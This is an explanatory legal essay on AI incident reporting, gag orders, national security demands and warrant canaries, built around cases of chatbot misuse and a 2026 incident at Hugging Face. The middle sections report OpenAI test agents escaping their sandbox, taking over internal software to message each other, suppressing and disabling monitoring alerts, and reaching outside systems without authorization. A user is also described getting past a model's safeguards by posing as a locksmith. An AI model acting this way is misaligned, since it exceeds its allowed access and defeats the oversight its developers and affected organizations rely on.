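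The question about Sherlock Holmes was only a clue to a suspect's identity, but the Grok prompts, if the allegations are true, were part of the harm, which makes the case an incident of user misuse. The warrant remained sealed, but an FBI affidavit in the criminal case described what the agents had received. Readers learned from this court record that the government had demanded the chats and that the model had produced the videos.

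### National security letters and FISA orders

The government follows different secrecy rules when it seeks records for intelligence purposes. The FBI issues national security letters without a judge's approval. These letters can require a company to reveal basic details such as a customer's name, address and length of service, but not the content of chats.

The FBI can forbid a company to disclose a national security letter by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or may interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. This "may" standard is easier to meet than the "will" standard that a judge must apply under section 2705(b). A company that objects can go to court or notify the government that it wants a judge to review the ban. After such a notice, the government has 30 days to ask a court to keep the ban in place.

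The FBI periodically reviews old bans on disclosing national security letters. When it lifts one, Microsoft tells the customer. A user of a company that follows this practice could therefore learn of a letter years later.

FISA orders can require companies to hand over content. They come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. Under Section 702, the court approves the government's surveillance program once a year. The government then sends companies directives to hand over the communications of particular foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. A company can challenge a directive before the same court. Microsoft states that the law bars recipients from ever disclosing a FISA order, so a promise to notify users when secrecy ends would never take effect for these orders.

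In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 and widened the group of companies that must help with surveillance to include service providers with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. An AI developer could fit that description even if a court held that it was not a provider under the 1986 definitions. The renewal was due to expire in April 2026. If the law lapses, surveillance can continue under existing directives until the surveillance court's latest yearly approval expires, and companies must still keep past directives secret.

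### Why the figures come in wide bands

Before 2014, companies could publish nothing about the national security demands they received. Microsoft and others sued, and the government agreed to let them publish approximate figures. Congress wrote a version of that agreement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which lets companies choose how wide a numerical range to report. A company that wants to report a narrower range has to combine different kinds of demand or wait longer to publish.

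| Width of band | What the company reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Letters and FISA orders separately, every six months | Microsoft, January–June 2025: 0–499 FISA orders for content, affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts |
| 250 | All national security demands together, every six months | OpenAI, July–December 2025: 0–249 demands, affecting 0–249 accounts |
| 100 | All national security demands together, once a year, after a year's delay | Anthropic, 2024: 0–99 demands, targeting 0–99 accounts |

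The statute also allows bands of 1,000, with a more detailed breakdown of the kinds of FISA order.

In 2014, Twitter tried to publish its exact numbers for the second half of 2013 and gave the FBI a draft report containing them. The FBI replied that the numbers were classified. Twitter sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish them, and the case lasted nine years.

In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the restriction. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching and when its attention shifted. They also held that Twitter was not entitled to the procedures that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires of film censors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

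The decision binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The government's reasoning is easier to accept for a messaging service than for an AI developer, which may receive few demands. But a small total could reveal more. If a developer reported no demands for two years and then reported three demands, a foreign agency whose staff had just started using the developer's chatbot could infer that the demands concerned them.

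### What "0–99" means

Anthropic's figure for 2024 means that it received at most 99 national security letters and FISA orders, which targeted at most 99 accounts. It may have received none, since the lowest band has to start at zero. Anthropic reported the same range for 2023.

The limit on accounts is more useful than the limit on orders because a small number of orders can affect many people. Microsoft's 0–499 orders affected more than 33,000 accounts. Anthropic's range for accounts rules that out for 2024, but it does not cover 2025 or 2026, when the company was much larger. Because of the one-year delay, Anthropic could not publish a figure for 2025 under this option until 2027.

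Readers can sometimes infer more than a reported range was meant to reveal. Microsoft reported receiving 0–499 national security letters in the first half of 2025, which alone could mean none, but it also reported that they affected 500–999 accounts, so it must have received at least one. Anthropic's two ranges both start at zero, so readers can't tell whether it received any.

Some companies report zero, which they can do because they have no order to keep secret. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, lists "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025 in its *National Security* table. Anthropic could presumably have done the same for 2024 if it had received nothing, so a suspicious reader might conclude from "0–99" that it had received something.

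A company that reports "0–99" orders may have received none. Switching from "none" one year to "0–99" the next would reveal that it had received its first order, so a careful lawyer might advise a young company to use the band from the start.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies have deliberately used this kind of change to signal that they received a secret order. They regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. If one arrives, they leave the statement out of their next report, which is meant to alert readers. The name comes from the canaries miners used to detect gas. The legal theory is that the government can forbid a company to speak but can't easily force it to publish a lie.

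Reddit included a canary in its transparency report for 2014 and dropped it from the report for 2015. Its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Users reasonably suspected that Reddit had received a secret order, but they couldn't learn what kind, when it came or whom it concerned.

American courts have not settled whether a company may signal a secret order by removing a warrant canary, a published statement that it has received no such orders. A judge could decide that removing the statement discloses the order as clearly as announcing it would. The statement may also disappear because the company's lawyers are cautious or an employee forgot to renew it, and readers can't distinguish these causes from a real order.

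OpenAI's report on the second half of 2024 has no section on national security demands, while its report on the second half of 2025 has one, with the range 0–249. The missing section could be read as an unintended canary, which would imply that OpenAI received its first secret order in between, but it's at least as likely that a fast-growing company adopted the format that larger ones already used.

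A canary also works only once. A developer could publish a statement that it had never received a gag order under section 2705(b), but it would have to remove the statement after the first routine warrant that came with one. Readers could not learn about any later gag orders from the statement's absence. In the warehouse case, a canary would help only if the developer had never received a gag order before, and even then readers would not learn that the police were looking at a failure of the model.

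## What AI developers must report, or promise to report, about incidents

A developer may report an incident to the public, a regulator, other developers, or the people or companies harmed. US states with AI incident-reporting laws require reports only to a regulator, and only about very few events. Data breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information, though some let police delay the notice. Nearly all other reporting depends on what a developer has promised or chooses to do.

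| Audience | What the law requires | What developers promise |
|---|---|---|
| The public | No general duty to publish an account of an incident | Periodic threat reports, and sometimes an account of a particular incident |
| A regulator | Reports of some serious incidents in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 | Sharing sensitive information with governments where the developer considers it appropriate |
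| Other developers | Nothing | Confidential sharing through an industry body |
| Affected third parties | Notice of stolen personal data | Notice in cases that meet the developer's own criteria |

### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The companies also promised to disclose how they carried out these plans, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

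The commitments don't define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one. A company that said nothing about a break-in by its own model could argue that it had kept the commitments, because publishing the details might help attackers.

The safety frameworks that followed mostly describe what a company will test for and which safeguards it will add. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google stated that it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That promise concerns risks and might not cover an event that has already happened. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances,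 according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Other developers may hear of an incident through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to attack or manipulate the models, and worrying new capabilities. The sharing is voluntary and confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or how quickly.

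In the warehouse case, the forum would be the most useful channel. The developer's staff could tell other members which kinds of questions got past the model's safeguards without publishing instructions that arsonists could use. A developer outside the forum, or someone who runs an open model on their own computers, might never get the warning.

The public learns about misuse mainly from threat reports, in which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe attempts to abuse their models and how they responded. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organizations. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. Before publishing the report, it banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

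No law set that two-month timetable or required Anthropic to publish. Threat reports are a good source on attackers' methods, but they can't show how common misuse is, because each company chooses which cases to publish. A company has more reason to publish a case in which its staff caught the attacker than one like the warehouse plot, in which the model helped for two weeks and nobody noticed.

The newest promises are in the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at a White House meeting on September 29, 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors'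 reports.

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls are supposed to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. An auditor might well discover an incident that a company had kept quiet, but the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, so it seems the company can still choose whether to tell anyone else.

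The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord says Congress might later turn its steps into law. Duball reported in October that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific.

### What the law requires developers to tell a regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models, those that need more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which the statute limits to four kinds of event:

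- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

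A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. None of this requires a user's name or chats, which makes reporting easier because the Stored Communications Act limits what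 a provider can give an agency without legal process.

The public doesn't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

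New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the laws in New York, California and Illinois (SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but they will cover the same few events.

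The EU's AI Act is broader. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads "directly or indirectly" to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
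- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" means for these developers, but a July 2025 code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

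| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, with or without a catastrophe |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
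| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What the developer still decides | Whether a deception shows "materially increased" risk; how much detail to give | The same question about deception | Whether its model led to the harm; whether to sign the code |

SB 53 has no clause that delays an incident report because police are investigating. It lets developers redact the frameworks and other safety documents they publish when necessary to comply with federal or state law, but this doesn't apply to the reports they file with California's Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers may have thought redactions unnecessary there because those reports are already confidential.

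The EU's reporting duty has no such clause either. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, partly to protect criminal proceedings. As Arnold and Llerena note, the Commission and member states may share it with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. A US agency could therefore, in principle, learn of an American developer's incident from EU authorities.

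### Why misuse by a user rarely qualifies

If the man in the warehouse case had carried out his plan and killed a night guard, the developer would not have had to report it under SB 53. Nobody stole the model, it did not escape anyone's control or deceive its developer, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Even a mass shooting that a chatbot had encouraged would usually fall outside the four categories, because a shooter with an ordinary gun doesn't need expert help with a weapon of mass destruction.

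In the EU the same fire might be reportable, since the definition includes indirect causes and a single death. The developer could argue that the arsonist caused the death and the chatbot only answered questions. That argument would weaken with stronger evidence that the model had supplied something he needed. The developer holds most of this evidence, in the chats, and also makes the first decision about whether the death is reportable.

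If the police arrest the man before he lights anything, he has harmed nobody, and neither law requires a report. The staff who found the flaw would still know something useful to other developers, but whether they shared it would depend on the forum's agreement and their company's policy.

Model theft is another odd gap in California's rules. If a foreign government copied a developer's most capable model, the theft wouldn't be reportable until it caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe, though most people would consider the theft itself a serious incident. The EU's code covers this better, because its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches expressly includes the theft of a model's weights.

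### How the Hugging Face incident became public

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to their hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Outsiders learned what happened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
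| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The models had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI | There had been warning signs since May |
| September | OpenAI | There had been six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior |
| September 30 | OpenAI | It had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times |

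OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were investigating the same event. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alarm went off about one of OpenAI's tests. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

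OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day, describing the findings as preliminary and promising a technical report. In updates on July 28 and 29, the company said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would write their own assessment of the models' behavior.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told the authorities and the public sooner than any of three reporting rules would have required. Counting from July 20, New York's 72-hour limit would have ended on July 23, had the law been in force. The EU code's five-day limit would have ended on July 25, and California's limit on August 4. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement, according to KQED.

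But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was collecting evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The agents' connection to OpenAI would probably have come out anyway, so OpenAI had a strong reason to disclose it first. A developer whose model broke into a company that never noticed would be under much less pressure. KQED reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape by a different model one day earlier, which is some evidence that it would have spoken up without that pressure.

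The August report also contained the most embarrassing details. In May, agents had begun using a piece of internal software to leave messages for one another. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about a test of the same kind, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the internal software. The responders repaired it, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

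OpenAI concedes in the report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Those signals also show a weakness in deadlines that run from discovery, since a developer that monitors its models badly finds out later and so gets more time to report. If OpenAI "discovered" a problem on July 5, a 15-day limit would have expired on July 20, the day it found the link to Hugging Face. If it discovered nothing until July 20, the limit would have run into August.

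OpenAI also controlled much of what the outside reviewers could learn. In the autumn it fired three safety employees over what it called mishandling of sensitive information. Duball, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, and that one had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research. The three dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press. Whichever account is right, a developer that voluntarily invites reviewers can also set the terms on which its staff talk to them.

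### Why SB 53 did not require a report

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's view was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The first three categories are easy to rule out because the attack injured nobody and Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

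The incident comes closer to fitting the fourth category, deception by a model. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking inside a closed environment. KQED therefore went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the test arguably falls outside the exclusion. Their reading is better, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by calling whatever it was doing at the time an evaluation.

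They find the other two parts of the definition harder to satisfy. It isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI rather than using every available means to finish a task. An attack that caused limited financial loss and no injuries also doesn't obviously demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death.

The opposing argument is that a legislature worried about autonomous cyberattacks would want to hear about models that can plan and carry out a break-in at another company with nobody directing them. SB 53 lists such attacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen. But whether risk has "materially increased" is a matter of degree, and the developer makes the first judgment. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an event reveals a greater risk until someone has investigated it, and that the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

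A later discovery fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Subverting a developer's monitoring is very close to the statute's wording. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because the agents were doing internal work. OpenAI could still say that the agents hadn't deceived anyone or that they hadn't increased the risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, the public may not find out whether OpenAI filed one.

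The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The form California requires has no place for most of this information. OpenAI answered many of these questions in a 38-page report it published voluntarily in August.

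### Who tells the companies that were affected

Hugging Face found the attack itself. Other organizations had to rely on OpenAI to tell them that its agents had been in their systems. SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty don't require a developer to tell affected organizations, since the reports under both go to a government office. If the agents had copied people's personal information, a data breach law might have required notice to those people. But an agent can use a company's server to reach other systems without taking anyone's data.

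OpenAI has set its own criteria for notifying other organizations about incidents. By September 30, Duball reported, it had notified 100 organizations in cases where its models had bypassed an outside party's security controls, might have interfered with an online service, or had otherwise harmed someone's website or service. Other reports that autumn described its models accessing government websites in Australia and the United States without authorization.

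These criteria are fairly generous, because the word "might" means that OpenAI doesn't need proof of damage before it tells someone. But they apply only to incidents that OpenAI has found, and the company can change them. Nobody outside would know if it raised the threshold for notification. In the August report, OpenAI described a new response plan that specifies who inside the company decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate".

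Software makers are in a somewhat better position, because the security industry has long had a custom of privately telling a vendor about a new flaw and giving it time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI followed this custom when it told the maker of the internal software about its flaw on July 6, but outsiders did not learn how the models had found the flaw until much later. AI developers have no equally settled custom for telling one another that a model has misbehaved in a new way.

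### State and federal investigations

Attorneys general responded publicly from the start. In August a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Later that month Alabama, which had joined the letter, announced that it had subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

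California opened a formal investigation in September and followed with a subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). None of these officials had a reason to hide what they were doing, since OpenAI already knew it was the target and politicians investigating an unpopular event usually want voters to know.

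The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been less open. Duball reported on October 2, based on press accounts, that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, but a company that receives its demands can usually say so. After the White House meeting, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse frontier models, but did not include the FTC.

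On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is relying on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He therefore did not need to show that SB 53 had required a report. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that its tests endanger anyone with a computer on the internet.

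The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It cited its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. No other developer has published as much about a failure of this kind. According to KQED, by July only OpenAI and Anthropic, among leading developers, had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Companies that publish their failures give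 prosecutors more material than those that don't, so the suit could discourage other developers from disclosing theirs.

The state's strongest evidence against that defense is the gap between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

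Some of the 53 incidents may have been trivial. An agent that briefly reaches a website it was supposed to avoid has escaped control in a sense, but may not have come close to causing serious harm. OpenAI's criteria for notices concern effects on outsiders, so it might reasonably have left out events that stayed inside its own network. But without a list of all the incidents, neither the state nor the public can tell whether OpenAI disclosed the 27 most serious or the 27 that outsiders were most likely to discover.

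The money at stake is small by OpenAI's standards. The state wants up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total up to $400,000. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which the state has also requested, could cost the company far more than the fines.

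The lawsuit has already made public a total that the reporting laws would have kept confidential. If SB 53 had covered all of these incidents, OpenAI would have described each one to the emergency office, and the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymous summary. Bonta obtained the total through an investigation he had announced himself, and he was free to include it in a public complaint.

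## What a nondisclosure order does to an incident report

The state investigations that followed the Hugging Face attack were public, and OpenAI was free to write about the attack throughout. Police who investigate a user of a chatbot usually want secrecy, at least at first. If the user's crime is also an incident, a gag order might seem to keep the developer from reporting it. That worry rests on five claims:

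- Serious incidents lead to criminal investigations.
- Investigators demand records from the developer and obtain a gag order.
- The order covers what an incident report would say.
- Developers rarely persuade a prosecutor or a judge to narrow an order.
- The order lasts until the information is no longer useful.

When a user has misused a model, most of these claims are at least partly true. But the claim about what an order covers is mostly false, and the others depend on it. An order that doesn't cover the facts of an incident can't stop a developer from reporting them, however long the order lasts.

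### Which incidents lead to a gag order

Police investigate almost any incident in which someone deliberately hurts other people. They are less likely to investigate a failure of the developer's own model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the demands that became public came from state attorneys general using civil powers. Most of the 80 or more times OpenAI lost control of its agents probably led to no criminal investigation. When someone steals from a developer, the developer often calls the police itself.

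A criminal investigation doesn't always produce a gag order. Prosecutors can get one under section 2705(b) only with a demand for a customer's records, and they must give a judge reason to believe that disclosure will do harm. In many mass shootings the gunman dies and can't flee or threaten witnesses, so prosecutors would have to point to some other danger, such as an accomplice.

Investigators have the best case for secrecy when a suspect is free and doesn't know that the police are looking for him. Gag orders are therefore most likely when a crime is still being prepared or the culprit hasn't been identified. Some of these cases will be near misses, like the plot to burn the warehouse. If the fire never happens, no journalist will report on it, so the developer may be the only possible source of a public account. This is a good reason to worry about gag orders even if few of them concern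 incidents.

The number is probably small. If government requests to OpenAI for content came with gag orders as often as requests to Meta did in 2019, about 98 of the 146 that OpenAI received in the first half of 2026 would have had one. That is a rough guess, since some of the requests may have come from abroad. In many of these cases, the chats were presumably just evidence, as in the Palisades fire prosecution, and the model had done nothing worth reporting.

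### Whether developers can get an order narrowed in time

Providers have a mixed record in court. ABC Corp. lost, and Twitter lost one case and later won another as X. Providers seem to do better in private talks with prosecutors.

In those court cases, the provider wanted to tell the user, or someone close to the user, about the demand, which is what a gag order is meant to prevent. A developer that wants to describe a flaw in its own model is asking to disclose much less. The prosecutor in the warehouse case needs the man to stay unaware of the warrant, but telling other developers that their models may explain how to disable an alarm would do little harm to the investigation. No court seems to have published a ruling on such a request, so it is too early to conclude that AI developers would rarely succeed.

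Gag orders last too long for incident reporting. A federal order usually lasts up to a year, but another developer whose model has the same flaw would want a warning within days.

Other developers don't need to know that a particular agency served a warrant on a particular date, though the user and anyone who studies surveillance have a strong interest in knowing. A year's delay harms incident reporting only if the order also covers what the model did.

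### Why the facts of an incident are not the demand

A gag order under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b) prohibits a developer from disclosing the "existence" of a demand, but it does not cover the facts of an incident. The developer can report that users can prompt its model into helping with a break-in without revealing that a warrant exists.

Two court decisions support this distinction. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order on Twitter partly because it restricted only what the company had learned through its involvement in the investigation. In *Butterworth v. Smith*, a newspaper reporter wanted to write about matters he had testified on before a grand jury. The Supreme Court protected his right to publish what he knew before he testified, but did not decide whether he could publish what he had learned from the grand jury. Neither case involved an incident report, but they give a developer a good argument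 that an order silencing it about what it already knew would raise a serious First Amendment problem.

The effect depends on how the judge worded the order. Suppose the developer's staff had found the warehouse chats themselves, banned the man and called the police. The police said they were opening an investigation, and the warrant arrived a week later.

| What a report might say | If the order covers only the warrant | If it also covers "the investigation" |
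|---|---|---|
| The model told a user who posed as a locksmith how to disable an alarm | Allowed | Allowed |
| The developer banned a user who seemed to be planning an arson | Allowed | Allowed |
| The developer reported him to the police | Allowed | Risky, because it suggests an investigation |
| The police are investigating him | Allowed, because the developer already knew | Forbidden |
| The police have a warrant for his chats | Forbidden | Forbidden |

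Other developers could fix their own models using only the information in the first row. A regulator would also want to know about the ban and the call to the police, but no version of the report has to mention the warrant.

### Where the distinction is harder to apply

In the original warehouse case, the developer's staff read the chats only because they were answering the warrant. A prosecutor could argue that the staff learned of the flaw through their involvement in the investigation. The developer could reply that the chats were already in its own files and that no investigator told it anything about the model. The developer has the better argument under the statute, because a description of the flaw doesn't disclose that anyone has demanded records.

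The developer can also avoid most of the dispute by testing the model. Its staff can write their own questions about an imaginary building, check whether the model gives the same help, and report the result. The report would describe the test rather than the man's chats, which section 2702 already restricts the developer from quoting. The developer can leave out why it ran the test, but it shouldn't claim that it found the flaw in routine testing, because that would be false.

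Facts that come only from investigators are a bigger problem. A detective might tell the developer that the man had bought petrol and copied a key, or that a friend of his had asked a competitor's chatbot the same questions. The word "existence" doesn't literally cover those facts, but the developer could hardly publish them without revealing that it had been talking to the police. It may then be able to report the flaw but not how close the flaw came to causing a fire. That would weaken the report, since a model's bad advice is more alarming if the man was about to use it than if he was only boasting.

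If the order also covers "the investigation", the developer can ask the judge to remove the phrase, but it has to obey the order in the meantime.

A report that doesn't mention a demand might still let the suspect guess that there is one. If a developer writes about a user who asked how to get past the guard dog at a furniture warehouse, that user will probably recognize himself. He learns only that the developer has read his chats, but he may suspect that the police are involved and throw away his tools. A prosecutor could then tell the judge that the developer had notified him indirectly.

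Other developers usually don't need the details that identify a user, such as the guard dog or the date, but they do need to know which story got past the model's safeguards. Timing is easier to manage if the developer publishes on a fixed schedule, because a sudden post about arson might suggest a new warrant, while a threat report that comes out every March and September doesn't.

Cautious lawyers may stop more reports than the orders themselves do. A developer that publishes a case could be in contempt of court if a judge decides that it disclosed a warrant. The developer usually faces no penalty for leaving the case out of a voluntary threat report, so its lawyers have a reason to advise leaving it out. They may not be able to tell the report's writers why.

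No public record shows how often nondisclosure orders lead developers to leave cases out of threat reports. Readers can't notice the omission of a case they never knew about, and the developer can't explain it without hinting at the order. The argument that lawyers overreact to these orders is therefore based on their incentives, not on known examples.

### A threat report in draft when the warrant arrives

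Suppose a developer's staff discover in April that a user is running romance scams with the company's model. They ban his account and write two pages about his methods for a threat report due on June 1. On May 20, the company receives a federal warrant for his chats, with a one-year gag order.

The developer can publish the two pages because it learned everything in them before the warrant arrived, as the dated draft proves. The developer can't add that the government has asked for the chats. If the draft mentions that the developer reported the man to the police, that sentence can stay unless the order also covers the investigation. In that case, the developer should cut the sentence or ask for permission to publish it.

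The prosecutor might ask the company to hold the case back, perhaps because the scammer hasn't noticed that anyone is looking for him. The gag order doesn't require the company to agree, but the company might reasonably wait a few weeks or remove details about the victims that would identify the scammer. Meanwhile, it could tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum how the scam worked, but not that a warrant had arrived, because they are "other persons" too.

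It also helps if the developer never mentions government demands in its accounts of individual cases. If it usually writes "we have received no request from the police", readers will notice when the sentence is missing.

### A subpoena for the developer's own logs

Suppose that during an internal test, a model gets into a dental clinic's booking system and deletes a month of appointments. A federal grand jury subpoenas the test logs and the staff's emails about them.

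The developer can report the incident, publish the logs and disclose the subpoena. The logs are its own records, so section 2705(b) doesn't apply, and grand jury secrecy doesn't bind a witness. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court to silence the developer under the All Writs Act. A developer that stays quiet because it fears charges or a lawsuit does so by choice.

If a customer was running the model as an agent, the logs would include the customer's instructions, and investigators could demand them with a warrant and a gag order. The developer would have to keep the warrant secret, but it could still report, for example, that an agent had deleted a clinic's appointments, and it could tell the clinic.

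"Any other person" includes victims such as the clinic, but the gag order only stops the developer from telling them about the warrant. The developer can still explain how the agent got in, so that the clinic can close the gap and restore its data. If the logs contain the customer's own words, the developer should describe the agent's actions in general terms.

### A warrant served on the cloud host

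In a different case, the FBI suspects an engineer at a developer of copying the weights of its newest model for a foreign buyer, and thinks a senior manager may be helping him. It doesn't know whom to trust at the company, so it serves a warrant on the cloud host that stores the company's files. A judge forbids the host to tell anyone for a year.

The gag order doesn't bind the developer or forbid an incident report here, but the developer doesn't know about the theft, and the order can delay the discovery that would lead to a report. Reporting deadlines don't help, because they generally start when the developer finds out, which could take a year.

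This is the most damaging of the four cases. The developer can't change its passwords or search for other copies, and it may keep giving the engineer access to new models. The distinction between the demand and the facts doesn't help, because the company under the order is the host, which knows about the demand but may not know about the theft.

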